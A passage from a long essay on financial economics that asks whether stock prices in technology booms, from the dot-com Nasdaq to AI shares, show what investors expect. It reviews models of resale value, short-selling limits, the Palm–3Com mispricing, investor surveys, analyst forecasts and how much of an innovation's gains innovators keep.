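Someone watching the Nasdaq fall in 2001 could not have used Pástor and Veronesi's model with much confidence, because prices also fall when a technology loses its promise. A rising beta might help distinguish that kind of fall from the one the model predicts, and Pástor and Veronesi think the rise would be hard to explain with theories of irrational investors. But their Nasdaq estimates use about two years of daily returns, so the signal would come late.

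The basic version of the model also doesn't match what happened to profits. In the model, prices fall during a run of good news about productivity and profits, but according to the 2004 draft, Nasdaq companies went from earning about 10% a year on book value in the 1990s to losing about 20% in 2001. Part of that drop came from write-offs on bad acquisitions, which explain most of a loss of over $50 billion at JDS Uniphase, a maker of optical equipment. Even so, investors had good reason to expect lower profits, which could explain much of the crash without any rise in the discount rate.

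The model does not predict overinvestment either, such as the billions of dollars spent in the 1990s on optical fibre that was still unused when Pástor and Veronesi wrote. They accept that irrationality may have played a part in both the overinvestment and the share prices. Their model shows that a boom and crash can happen without irrationality, but it seems less likely to explain most of what happened to the Nasdaq.

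### AI shares as insurance

In the 2009 model, wide adoption lowers the value of the new companies' shares because the shares do badly when investors are already poorer. Shares can instead become more valuable if a technology makes companies richer but the people who invest in them poorer. A translator who fears losing her income to AI might buy shares in AI companies as insurance, because they would pay out when she most needed the money. She would accept a low average return, and so pay a high price, even if she thought she was unlikely to lose her income.

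Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas developed a general version of this idea, displacement risk, in 2012. In their model, as described in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), innovation brings in new companies that displace existing ones and the people who depend on them. Investors can't protect themselves by buying shares in companies that don't exist yet, so they buy the nearest substitute, today's growth companies. This raises the price of those shares and lowers their returns.

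Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applied the idea to AI. AI agents generated all of his paper except the preface and most of an appendix on how they produced it. He gave them a set of tests and a page-and-a-half outline, picked the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors himself. In the preface he warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The results on share prices do not depend on it.

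In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. When one occurs, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies multiply by 3.2, while dividends from other companies rise by only 20%. An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer household, and under the paper's assumption about risk aversion, it is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much after a singularity as it would be otherwise. Households therefore price shares as if a singularity were about three times as likely as they believe it to be.

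If investors put the chance of a singularity at 1% a year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends and other shares at 13.3. At 0.1% a year, the gap almost disappears, with ratios of 10.4 and 9.8. The possibility of human extinction makes AI shares less attractive, because the insurance they provide is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. In the 1% case, if one singularity in five ended in extinction, AI shares would trade at 1.7 times the valuation of other shares instead of twice.

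The premium also requires that households cannot buy better protection. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI companies privately, so households can buy only the publicly listed shares. If anyone could buy a stake in the private companies, most of the premium would disappear.

AI shares could be expensive because investors fear transformation and buy the shares as insurance against it. The high price would still be evidence that they take transformation seriously, since people don't insure against things they consider impossible. But a forecaster who read the price as ordinary optimism about profits would overestimate how likely investors think transformation is, and would wrongly assume that they expect to benefit from it.

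Chen's evidence that investors think this way is weak. Chen notes that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that the Nasdaq contains much besides AI and that part of the difference comes from earnings growth. Investors who simply expected AI companies to become very profitable could have produced the same gap. A better test would be whether people whose jobs are most exposed to AI buy more AI shares.

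The size of the premium depends on the marginal investor, the buyer or seller whose valuation sets the current price. In Chen's model, this is a household that AI would make poorer. If wealthy people who live mainly off their investments set the price instead, the premium could be much smaller, because AI might well make them richer and leave them no reason to pay extra for insurance. If the marginal investor in the model shared in the 50% rise in consumption, a dollar after a singularity would be worth only a fifth as much to that investor as a dollar otherwise. With the same 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares would be only about 4% higher than that of other shares, compared with about 100% higher when the marginal investor expects to lose.

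## Speculation and the difficulty of betting against a boom

The investors in the last section cared about what their shares would eventually pay, whether they were hedging against AI or hoping for a small chance of very large profits. Many buyers in a boom don't keep their shares long enough for that to matter. UBID, an online auction company, went public in December 1998. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate that over the next few weeks its average investor held the shares for about two trading days.

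Someone who plans to sell an asset soon needs to know what other people will pay for it then. Resale value is the part of a price that comes from the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic. If resale value is large, premise 2 fails, and anyone who calculates the growth implied by the price will attribute to investors expectations they may not have.

### A price that nobody thinks the share is worth

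*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) showed that a share can cost more than any investor thinks it is worth, even if all of them calculate correctly.

In a simple example, a share will make one payment, and news about the company will come out first. Everyone agrees that good and bad news are equally likely, but two groups of investors would interpret the news differently. Group A would value the share at 80 after good news and 40 after bad news. Group B thinks the news is irrelevant and would value the share at 60 either way. Investors ignore discounting and risk, each group has enough money to buy all the shares, and nobody can sell short.

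| | After good news | After bad news | Average, before the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's valuation | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Group B's valuation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Price | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Before the news, both groups think the share is worth 60 to someone who has to keep it. But the owner can sell it after the news. Group A will pay 80 if the news is good, and group B will still pay 60 if it is bad, so the share will sell for 70 on average, and buyers bid today's price up to 70.

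Investors in group A plan to sell after bad news and those in group B after good news, because each group thinks the other will then overpay by 20. Each group therefore sees the right to resell as a one-in-two chance of gaining 20, which is worth 10. No investor expects a payment of 70, so a forecaster who took the price of 70 as the payment investors expect would be wrong.

In Harrison and Kreps's example, a share pays either $1 or nothing in each period, forever, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents now. One group thinks a dividend makes another one likely next time, and the other thinks the opposite. After a period with no dividend, the more optimistic group would pay at most $1.45 for the share if they had to hold it forever, but it trades at $1.85. The two groups trade the share back and forth as dividends start and stop. Every investor would expect to lose money if they bought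 at these prices and never sold.

The price is still evidence of what investors believe. In this model, it can't be lower than what the most optimistic investor would pay to hold the share forever. So if a forecaster has the discount rate right, the implied growth is a ceiling on what even the optimists expect. Resale value also depends on somebody's belief in the company, since group B pays extra only because group A might become enthusiastic about the share's future payment. If nobody could be persuaded that internet companies would make a fortune, there would be no enthusiasts to sell to.

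(Harrison and Kreps also found possible prices that are higher still because they include a "rational bubble" of the kind that Wang and Chen describe, but such a bubble can't survive if everyone knows when trading will end.)

### What short selling would change

The result depends on the ban on short selling. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one to return to the lender, profiting if the price has fallen. In the example, group B would want to do this after good news, when the share costs 80 and they think it is worth 60. Group A would want to do it after bad news.

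These extra sales would push the price down. If they moved it a quarter of the way from the keener group's valuation towards the other group's, the share would cost 75 after good news and 55 after bad news, and so 65 beforehand. If they moved it halfway, the share would cost 70 or 50 afterwards and 60 beforehand, and the resale value would be gone. Harrison and Kreps believed that some speculation would survive in a market with short selling, but they did not prove it. They also assumed that investors correctly foresee the share's price in every possible future situation, an assumption they called heroic. In a real boom, people may badly misjudge how eager the next buyers will be.

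Edward Miller had made a simpler argument in 1977. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises it as the claim that a share's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority, who are the ones trading it. Pessimists who can't sell short can only decline to buy. Suppose half of investors value a share at 65 and the other half at 55, and either half could buy all the shares. The price is 65. If the two valuations move apart to 80 and 40, the price rises to 80, although the average valuation is still 60. A boom can therefore come from growing disagreement about a technology, even if investors on average expect no more from it than before.

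Miller's argument weakens the forecaster's inference less than Harrison and Kreps's does, because in Miller's version somebody does think the share is worth 80. It would still be a mistake to treat that person as typical.

The evidence for Miller's argument is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overvaluation among shares that investors disagreed about and could not easily short, but no systematic overvaluation where only one of these conditions held. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares did better when analysts disagreed more about them, the opposite of Miller's prediction. The first paper's test seems more relevant because Miller's argument needs both conditions, and its result suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to make a share too expensive.

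Hong and Sraer (2016) argue in *Speculative Betas* that overpricing extends beyond the few shares that are hard to borrow. When investors disagree about the prospects of the whole market, they disagree most about high-beta shares, the ones that move most strongly with the market, and limits on short selling then make those shares too expensive. Given the Nasdaq's high beta, technology shares would have been among the most affected, so this overpricing could matter for a boom across the whole sector.

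### Overconfidence and trading volume

Harrison and Kreps did not explain why their investors disagree. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) attributes the disagreement to overconfidence. In an earlier draft (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002), two groups see the same information, including two streams of news about a company, but each group overestimates the accuracy of one stream. The more optimistic group changes as news comes in, and the share goes to whichever group currently values it more. Each buyer also gets the right to resell, so the price includes the value of all later resales. Each resale may bring only a tiny profit, but there are so many that their combined value can be large.

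Xiong (2013) points out in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that a large bubble can form even when investors' excessive optimism and pessimism cancel out, as long as their disagreements fluctuate enough. In the 2002 draft, the bubble grows with overconfidence and with the volatility of the company's underlying business. More informative news can also make it larger, because it gives investors more to disagree about. This seems to fit new technologies well, since they produce a lot of news and have no long record to show who interprets it correctly.

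The model also explains why people trade so much. Internet companies at times accounted for as much as 20% of dollar trading volume in the American stock market, though never for more than 6% of its value. Such heavy trading helps distinguish the resale explanation from Pástor and Veronesi's, which attributes the same high prices to uncertainty that all investors share. Investors who agree about how uncertain they are have little reason to trade with one another, so heavy trading is some evidence against premise 2.

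Turnover is poor evidence of how large the resale value is, though, and low turnover doesn't show that buyers are ignoring resale. When trading is nearly free, even a small cost makes investors in the model trade much less often. But Scheinkman and Xiong estimate that a tax of slightly more than 1% on each trade would shrink the bubble by only about 10%, because investors would make more from each sale. Scheinkman and Xiong note that this would be consistent with bubbles in housing, where buying and selling is expensive.

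Scheinkman and Xiong suggest that managers can take advantage of overconfident investors, for example by changing the company's name. A new name attracts analysts and journalists, which gives investors more information to disagree about and so raises the shares' resale value. If a company's shares jump because it has a more fashionable name, investors have learned nothing about its technology. But investors may also see a new name as a sign that the company is changing its business, so some of the jump could reflect expected profits.

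### Palm and 3Com

Researchers usually can't measure resale value directly, because they don't know the fundamental value to subtract from the price. Lamont and Thaler avoided this problem by finding pairs of shares where one included a claim on the other.

3Com made computer networking equipment and owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On March 2, 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give its shareholders the rest before the end of the year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares, and probably more, because 3Com also had a profitable business and over $10 a share in cash and securities.

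Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so 3Com should have been worth at least $145 a share. Instead 3Com fell from $104.13 to $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion in total. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both discussed the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted for more than two months.

This comparison avoids the joint-hypothesis problem. Investors could have bought the same stake in Palm for less through 3Com, however much they expected from handheld computers and whatever return they required. Neither optimism nor uncertainty about the technology explains why they paid $95.06 for a Palm share.

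Palm was one of several such cases. Lamont and Thaler found 18 companies between 1996 and 2000 that sold less than 20% of a subsidiary to the public and announced they would soon give the rest to their shareholders. In six cases, all involving technology companies, the parent was clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary. In five of the six, this lasted for at least two months. On paper, someone who bought the six parents and shorted the same dollar amount of the subsidiaries would have made an average of 30% by the day after the distribution was confirmed (or, in one case, the day after another company announced it was buying the parent).

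In practice, most people couldn't do this because they couldn't borrow the shares. In mid-March short sellers had borrowed and sold about 19% of Palm's public shares. By July the figure was 148%. It can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling increased, Palm became cheaper relative to 3Com.

Option prices also suggested that Palm was too expensive. On March 17, when Palm traded at $55.25, an investor could combine options with borrowed money to bet against it until November without borrowing shares, but this amounted to selling Palm at $39.12. A similar combination worked as a substitute for owning Palm until November and cost $42.62, 23% less than the share.

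It isn't clear why people bought Palm anyway. In about the first 20 days after the subsidiaries went public, an average of 38% of their tradable shares changed hands each day, compared with 7% for the parents. (The true figures are about half as high, because the Nasdaq also counted trades with dealers.) Institutions also owned less of the subsidiaries than of the parents. Lamont and Thaler think this could mean that buyers hoped to resell quickly and didn't care about a cheaper alternative that would pay off months later. It could also mean that buyers didn't know about the alternatives. Someone who had never thought of buying 3Com may have wanted Palm for its future profits and overpaid for them. Palm is therefore strong evidence that a price can be wrong, but weaker evidence that people bought it to resell.

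Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices were not wrong. Owners of the public Palm shares could lend them to short sellers for a fee of about 25% a year from April 10 to May 9 and about 50% a year after that. 3Com was not allowed to lend out its own Palm shares. If investors expect to earn $28 in fees on a $100 share before the distribution, only $72 of the price is for Palm itself, and 3Com's stake should be valued at $72 a share. The distribution might also have fallen through. In 30% of the 84 similar cases that Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford collected in 2002, the prices of parent and subsidiary never came back into line. After allowing for both factors, Cherkes and colleagues find that the rest of 3Com always had a positive value.

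Lamont and Thaler had already answered the argument about fees. When an owner lends a share to a short seller, the short seller sells it to someone else, who then owns it. However often this happens, investors as a group must hold as many shares as the company issued without earning lending fees on them. At Palm's highest price, those shares were worth $2.5 billion. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this remains a puzzle and suggest that the holders may have doubted that the distribution would happen. That could explain why the holders didn't buy 3Com, but not why they ignored the options, which tracked Palm whether or not the distribution took place, so Lamont and Thaler seem to be right.

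But a forecaster doesn't need to settle the dispute. Judging by the options, roughly a quarter of Palm's price in mid-March reflected something other than its future profits, whether lending fees, the hope of a quick resale or a mistake.

### Whether Palm was typical

Palm was unusual because so few of its shares were available to borrow. Most shares, especially those of large companies, are easy to short. Ofek and Richardson, cited by Lamont and Thaler, found that even internet shares cost on average only about one percentage point a year more to short than other shares. An extra cost of 1% a year can't explain a gap of 23%, so the difficulty of shorting that kept Palm's price high can't explain the high prices of the whole internet sector.

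Lamont and Thaler still think Palm has wider implications. Short sellers failed to correct its price even though anyone could see it was wrong and the bet carried little risk. Betting against the whole internet sector was much riskier, because nobody could prove what the sector was worth or say when its price would fall. Many investors thought internet shares were too expensive, but few shorted them. About 30% of American mutual funds were allowed to sell short, and only 2% did. This makes it plausible that a whole sector could stay overpriced for a long time, but it isn't evidence that the internet sector did.

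Better evidence about the sector comes from lock-ups, the periods after a company goes public when founders and early investors can't sell their shares. Ofek and Richardson found in 2003, according to Xiong, that the lock-ups of many internet companies ended in early 2000. An index of internet shares rose by nearly 1,000% between October 1998 and February 2000, then lost more than 80% of its value by the end of 2000. Insiders' sales put more shares on the market, so less optimistic investors had to buy some of them, and short sellers could borrow shares more easily. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) models this, with the value of the right to resell depending on how many shares can be traded.

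Investors know in advance when a lock-up will end. If they agreed about what a company would pay out and priced it accordingly, the date should make little difference to the price. So a fall in prices when lock-ups end would suggest that they had depended on a shortage of shares. This evidence applies to far more companies than Lamont and Thaler's six, but it is less conclusive. Xiong notes that internet companies were running out of cash around the same time and that higher interest rates may have contributed to the fall. Insiders also knew their companies well, so investors may have taken their sales as bad news about future profits. Premise 2 probably failed to some extent across the sector, but the timing of the crash doesn't show how much of the price was resale value.

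The clearest case of trading for resale comes from outside technology. Between 2005 and 2008, 18 Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave the holder the right to sell the company's shares at a fixed price. A boom in Chinese shares then pushed most share prices so far above these fixed prices that the warrants were almost certain to expire worthless. Anyone could check this by looking up the share price. But in a study that Xiong describes, Xiong and Yu found that investors kept buying the warrants for well above what they were worth. Warrants with essentially no value changed hands more than three times a day on average, and nearly twelve times on the last day of trading.

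China banned short selling, and many of the buyers were inexperienced, so American investors in 1999 may have behaved differently. But the warrants show that an asset can trade frantically at a high price even when nobody expects it to pay anything.

### Why informed investors join in

Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) explains why professional investors with billions of dollars might hold shares they know to be overpriced. The fact that such investors owned internet shares in 1999 therefore doesn't show that they believed in the companies.

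In their model, good news about a new technology makes share prices rise quickly, and at first the rise is justified. At some point prices overtake fundamental value, but less sophisticated investors keep pushing them up at the same rate because they believe in a "new economy". Professional investors notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. The price collapses when enough of them have sold or, if that never happens, when the bubble reaches a maximum size.

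A professional who sells too early misses further gains. Suppose an overpriced share rises by 5% a month more than a safe investment, and a crash would cost its owner 40%. Holding the share for another month is profitable on average if the chance of a crash that month is below about 11%. An investor who has only just noticed the overpricing may reasonably think that too few others have noticed yet to cause a crash, and keep the share.

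A bubble can last even when all the professionals know about it and together have enough money to end it. According to the standard argument, this should be impossible, because if everyone knows that the bubble can't last beyond a certain date, nobody will want to hold the shares just before it, so nobody will want to hold them just before that, and so on back to the present. But the professionals don't know when the overpricing began, so they don't know the final date either. If they notice the overpricing at sufficiently different times, too few of them ever sell at once to end the bubble.

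The model also explains why prices sometimes fall sharply on minor news. An announcement containing little information about profits can still prompt investors to sell at the same time.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but kept them because he expected the boom to continue. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses and said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." A forecaster who took the fund's holdings as evidence of confidence in internet companies would have been wrong.

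Abreu and Brunnermeier assume, without explaining why, that less sophisticated investors will keep buying. One fund manager's account also doesn't show how common his reasoning was. But staying out of the boom was risky for funds too. The Tiger Fund avoided technology shares because its manager thought they were too expensive, and it closed because its returns could not keep up with those of internet shares. When investors move their money from sceptical funds to funds that are still buying, the professionals left in the market near the peak are disproportionately those who believed in the boom or were willing to ride it.

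## Stories, past returns and what investors say they expect

A share's price doesn't show how many of its buyers believe in the company and how many, like Druckenmiller, are hoping to profit from a rise they distrust. Asking them is a more direct way to find out.

Suppose three people each buy the share from the earlier example, which costs $100 and earns $1 a year. A believer expects the technology to transform the economy and the company to earn $13 a share in ten years. An extrapolator has no view about earnings but expects the price to rise another 20% because it rose 40% last year. An imitator has no forecast and buys because her colleagues did. The three purchases push up the price equally, but only the believer's reflects an opinion about the technology.

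Two questions would help separate the believer, the extrapolator and the imitator. The first is whether they would still buy if they had to keep the share for ten years. Only the believer has a good reason to say yes. The second is what they would do if the price fell 20% next month without any news about the company. The believer would want to buy more, the extrapolator would cut his forecast, and the imitator would wait to see what her colleagues did. The long-running surveys include neither question. They mostly record what return investors expect from the whole stock market, so the evidence on motives is indirect.

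### What investors say about returns

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, brought together six American surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Individual investors, often more than 700 a month | Optimistic or pessimistic about share returns over the next year (in some years also a percentage) | 1996 |
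| Graham and Harvey | Over 200 chief financial officers a quarter | Return on the S&P 500 over the next year | 2000 |
| American Association of Individual Investors | Members | Bullish or bearish about the next six months | 1987 |
| Investors Intelligence | Over 120 investment newsletters, which editors classify | Bullish or bearish about the near term | 1963 |
| Shiller | Wealthy individuals | Whether the market will rise over the next year | 1999 |
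| University of Michigan | Consumers | Average yearly return over the next two to three years | 2000 |

Only Gallup, the American Association and the newsletters provide regular answers from before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. The financial officers' forecasts of share returns begin that October.

The groups tended to become optimistic at the same time. The correlation between the Gallup answers and those of the financial officers was 0.77, and the average across all pairs of surveys was 0.43.

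Investors became more optimistic after share prices rose. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* plots the Gallup answers against the market's return over the previous twelve months and says that the two lines "practically lie on top of each other". That overstates the fit a little, but the past year's return does explain 61% of the variation in the Gallup answers. After a year in which share prices rose by 20%, Gallup's respondents raised the return they expected by about 1.8 percentage points. The relationship is much weaker in the other surveys, and in Shiller's survey the past year's return alone explains almost none of the variation.

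On average across the surveys, the latest quarter's return influenced investors' expectations about ten times as much as the return from four quarters earlier. Once Greenwood and Shleifer controlled for past returns and the level of stock prices, earnings growth, unemployment and other economic measures explained little more of those expectations. This counts against premise 3, since people who based their forecasts on business news should have become more optimistic when business improved. But past earnings are a poor measure of news about a new technology, whose profits are mostly still to come.

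These investors' return forecasts also give reason to doubt that they were simply believers in the technology. Someone who expects the internet to make companies very profitable, and thinks prices already reflect that, should expect an ordinary return. Gallup's respondents expected more in January 2000, at the peak, when their forecast for the next year, converted to a percentage, was 14.3%. The lowest forecast was 3.9%, in February 2009, during the financial crisis. At the peak, they either thought that prices did not yet fully reflect the technology's value or expected prices to keep rising because they had been rising.

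One year of optimism can't justify a very high price by itself. If investors require a 10% return and have a fixed forecast of a share's price in a year, an expected return of 14.3% means the share is only about 4% too cheap today. But extrapolators base their forecasts on past returns. If they bid the price up by 4%, the past year's return is higher, so they expect a still higher price next year. Prices can keep rising until extrapolators run out of money or other investors sell them enough shares.

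### The return that investors required

Between 1998 and 2000 Gallup also asked respondents for the "minimum acceptable rate of return" on their own portfolios over the next twelve months. This is close to the discount rate, which forecasters usually have to assume when they calculate implied growth. The answers averaged 11.5%, and the monthly average never fell below 10.3%.

Under the earlier calculation, Cisco's buyers could have believed analysts' forecasts of 29.5% yearly earnings growth and accepted a return of 6% a year. On average, Gallup's respondents were not content with anything close to 6%. If investors required 11.5%, Cisco's earnings would have had to grow by about 36% a year for its P/E to fall to 20 over ten years. Investors also requiring 11.5% but expecting 29.5% growth for the whole decade could have justified the price only if they thought Cisco would trade at about 33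 times earnings at the end.

The answers also fit poorly with Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of the Nasdaq, which works best if investors accepted a low premium for risk. Treasury bills paid roughly 5% at the time, so an expected return of 11.5% implies a premium of more than six percentage points, about twice the premium in the main case described earlier.

Fourteen months of answers are weak evidence, though. Minimum acceptable returns rose and fell closely with expected returns, so respondents may have based their minimums only on the large gains they had got used to. They were also answering about a single year, while Cisco's price depended on what investors required over many years.

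The longer surveys raise a similar problem for any theory in which share prices rise because investors knowingly accept lower returns. Influential models of this kind predict that investors expect low returns in good times and high returns in bad times, but surveys find the opposite (Adam, Matveev and Nagel, 2021). In all six of Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys, investors tended to expect higher returns when share prices were high relative to dividends. If they meant what they said, willingness to accept lower returns is unlikely to be the main reason for high prices, which supports one part of premise 1.

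### Whether the answers mean anything

Many financial economists distrust surveys. Owen Lamont, whom Greenwood and Shleifer quote, ranked survey data on beliefs just above anecdotes, and Cochrane warned that answers depend on how respondents interpret the wording. An investor who says she expects high returns might mean that she expects high profits.

Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the questions are explicitly about returns, and that a chief financial officer surely knows what the return on the S&P 500 is. People also acted on their answers, with a correlation of 0.69 between the Gallup answers and the flow of money into share funds. This seems enough to show that the answers were more than noise, though someone who bought because everyone else was buying might also have given an optimistic answer.

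Investors' optimism was a poor guide to later returns. If their forecasts were right on average, actual returns would be one percentage point higher when forecasts were one point higher. In the Gallup data, returns relative to safe assets were instead about two points lower over the next year and about 7.5 points lower over the next three years. The one-year result is precise enough to reject the idea that forecasts were right on average, but not to show that optimism predicts low returns. The three-year result is much stronger statistically, but the Gallup data cover only about five separate three-year periods, including the falls after 2000 and 2007. The newsletters, with records since 1963, show a similar pattern over three years. In the financial officers' survey and Shiller's, the three-year relationship is also negative but too weak to distinguish from chance.

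Optimistic investors could only buy shares if someone sold to them, so the people in these surveys can't have been the whole market. Companies were among the sellers, and more of them went public in months when Gallup's respondents were optimistic (a correlation of 0.60). Founders who sell shares may know that the price is too high, but they may also need money to build something they believe in. A forecaster can't assume that the optimistic investors in a survey were the marginal investors who set the price.

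### What analysts forecast about profits

Profit forecasts are closer to what a believer would have in mind. Analysts at banks and brokers regularly estimate a company's annual earnings growth over the next three to five years. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, sorted American shares by these estimates every December from 1981 to 2015 and then tracked each tenth of the list.

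Analysts expected earnings in the top tenth to grow by 38% a year, compared with 4% in the bottom tenth. At 38% a year, a company's earnings would multiply by 3.6 in four years. Growth of 31.3% a year was enough to put a company among the fastest-growing 2% over ten years in the study that Ofek and Richardson used. Rapid growth is easier to sustain for four years than for ten, but analysts were forecasting it for the average company in a tenth of the market, and nearly a third of those companies were losing money.

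The companies in the top tenth had grown quickly before analysts became so optimistic, with average earnings per share rising by 56% in three years. Growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts, mostly within the first year. The top tenth returned an average of 3% in that year, while the bottom tenth returned 15%. Risk doesn't obviously explain the gap. The top tenth had higher betas and did worse when the market fell, so investors should have required a higher return for holding them.

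Bordalo and colleagues explain the mistake with the psychological idea of representativeness. People overestimate how common a type is in a group if it is more common there than elsewhere. For example, a positive test for a rare disease makes it more likely that a patient is ill, but a doctor may put the chance much too high. Similarly, a company whose earnings have grown fast is more likely than others to become the next Google. Suppose 1% of all companies and 5% of fast growers do so. Analysts who behave as if the figure for fast growers were 10% are right to look in that group, but they expect twice as many successes as there will be.

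The data fit this account fairly well. The top tenth contained an unusual number of exceptional performers, though fewer than analysts' forecasts implied. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that analysts reacted about twice as strongly to news as they should have. A forecaster can't simply halve the optimism in a boom on this basis, because the estimate comes from analysts' reactions to the earnings of individual companies over 35 years. Investors may misjudge a new technology by a different amount, or even in the other direction.

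*Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) combines the long-term forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 into a single index. The index was very high by historical standards in 1999 and 2000, and poor returns followed. It was low after the 2008 crash, and returns were then good. From 1981 onward, the index explains about a quarter of the variation in the market's return over the next five years, while forecasts of earnings one year ahead explain almost none of it.

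The index of analysts' growth forecasts helps to predict returns even after allowing for the ratio of prices to dividends, so it seems to contain something that prices alone do not. This matters because analysts might have worked backwards from share prices, asking what growth would justify them, and their forecasts would then be no more independent of prices than the forecaster's own calculation of implied growth. Analysts also raised their forecasts after several years of strong earnings growth, and actual growth then tended to fall short. This points to a real mistake about profits, although 39 years of returns contain fewer than eight separate five-year periods.

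For the dot-com boom, the forecasts are better evidence for premise 3 than the surveys of investors. Analysts expected exceptional profits, and the optimism reflected more than past share prices. Past earnings and the previous forecast leave about two-thirds of the variation in yearly revisions to the index unexplained, and news about a technology could explain some of it. But premise 5 failed for anyone who took the forecasts literally, and a forecast of profits over three to five years is weak evidence about whether the economy will look different in twenty years.

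The two kinds of evidence also suggest different mistakes. In the 2024 model, investors overestimate profits but expect an ordinary return on their shares, because the price already includes the profits they expect. The investors Greenwood and Shleifer studied expected unusually high returns. Investors could have made both mistakes in 1999 if analysts and the people who trusted them overestimated profits, and others bought because prices were rising as a result. A belief about technology would then have started the boom, and the buying that followed would have made it much larger.

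### Popular stories

An imitator may not have a forecast, but she has probably heard a story. Shiller has argued, most fully in *Narrative Economics*, that stories about the economy spread like diseases. People who hear a story may repeat it, and later they lose interest. Suppose that for every hundred people telling a story, thirty others start telling it each week and twenty stop. The number of tellers then grows by 10% a week. As fewer people are left who haven't heard the story, it gains fewer new tellers and eventually fades.

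Enthusiasm during a boom can rise and fall without any change in what anyone knows about the technology. A story may spread because it is simple, involves a celebrity, or has made somebody's neighbour rich. Shiller measures the spread by counting how often particular words and phrases appear in digitised newspapers and books, and looks for counts that rise and fall like cases in an epidemic.

The story may instead be an effect of the boom. Newspapers write more about the internet when internet shares double, so a count of articles will rise and fall with prices even if the articles persuade nobody to buy. A story that spreads only after prices have risen can't have started the rise, but it could still have prolonged it, and Shiller's account involves this kind of feedback. News coverage can also rise before prices do because journalists and investors are both responding to a real invention,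 so counting words can't show whether the story caused the boom, prolonged it or had no effect on it.

Both true and false stories about the internet spread widely in the late 1990s. Many predicted correctly that it would change how people shop, but inflated claims about the growth of internet traffic also spread. A story's popularity is weak evidence of whether it is true if a false story would have spread just as fast. A forecaster needs to know whether the people repeating the story had checked it, and whether they would have stopped if it had proved false. An engineer who measures traffic on her own network gives independent evidence, unlike a hundred investors who have read the same magazine article.

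### Asking whether it is a bubble

Some surveys ask investors directly whether shares are overvalued. Using individual responses to the Gallup survey, Annette Vissing-Jorgensen reported in 2003 that many investors thought the market was overvalued around the peak but did not expect it to correct quickly. Investors could therefore be optimistic about the next year's return while thinking that prices were too high. These investors resemble the professionals in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, though they may have had much less idea of when to sell.

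Professional investors have given similar answers about AI. In October 2025 a little over half of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said that AI shares were in a bubble. They could have said this without doubting the technology.

Suppose a share in an AI company costs $150. Discounted to today, it will be worth $300 if AI transforms the economy and $40 if it doesn't. A fund manager who puts the chance of transformation at 25% values the share at $105 and says it is in a bubble. Another, who puts the chance at 5%, values it at $53 and says the same. Anyone who puts the chance below about 42% should call it a bubble too. A forecaster who treated the two managers' answers as the same would miss that the first takes transformation very seriously.

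The word "bubble" adds to the confusion. A manager who puts the chance at 42% thinks the price is fair, but that the share is more likely than not to lose most of its value. If she takes "bubble" to mean a steep rise followed by a crash, she may also call it a bubble. Surveys would be more useful if they asked fund managers how likely AI is to transform the economy, what the shares would be worth if it did, and how long they intend to keep them.

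## Why company profits and economic transformation can diverge

The fund managers in the last example agreed that the AI share would be worth $300 if AI transformed the economy and $40 if it didn't. Real investors may disagree about those values. Someone who is certain that AI will transform the economy could still value the share at $40 because she expects competition to keep the company's profits low. A forecaster who took her low valuation as doubt about AI would be wrong. Premise 4, that the owners' profits track the technology's effect on the economy, fails in her case. It can also fail when a company earns high profits from a technology that doesn't transform the economy.

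### How much innovators keep

An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would profit only until others learned the method and gold became cheap. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 how much of an innovation's value the innovator usually keeps. His paper, which NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises, covers American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

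If a company finds a way to make a $100 product for $90 and nobody can copy it, the company can keep charging about $100 and pocket the difference. If rivals copy it immediately, the price drops to $90 and customers get the whole gain. So if innovators keep much of the gain, profits should rise noticeably with productivity. Nordhaus used this relationship to estimate that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2%.

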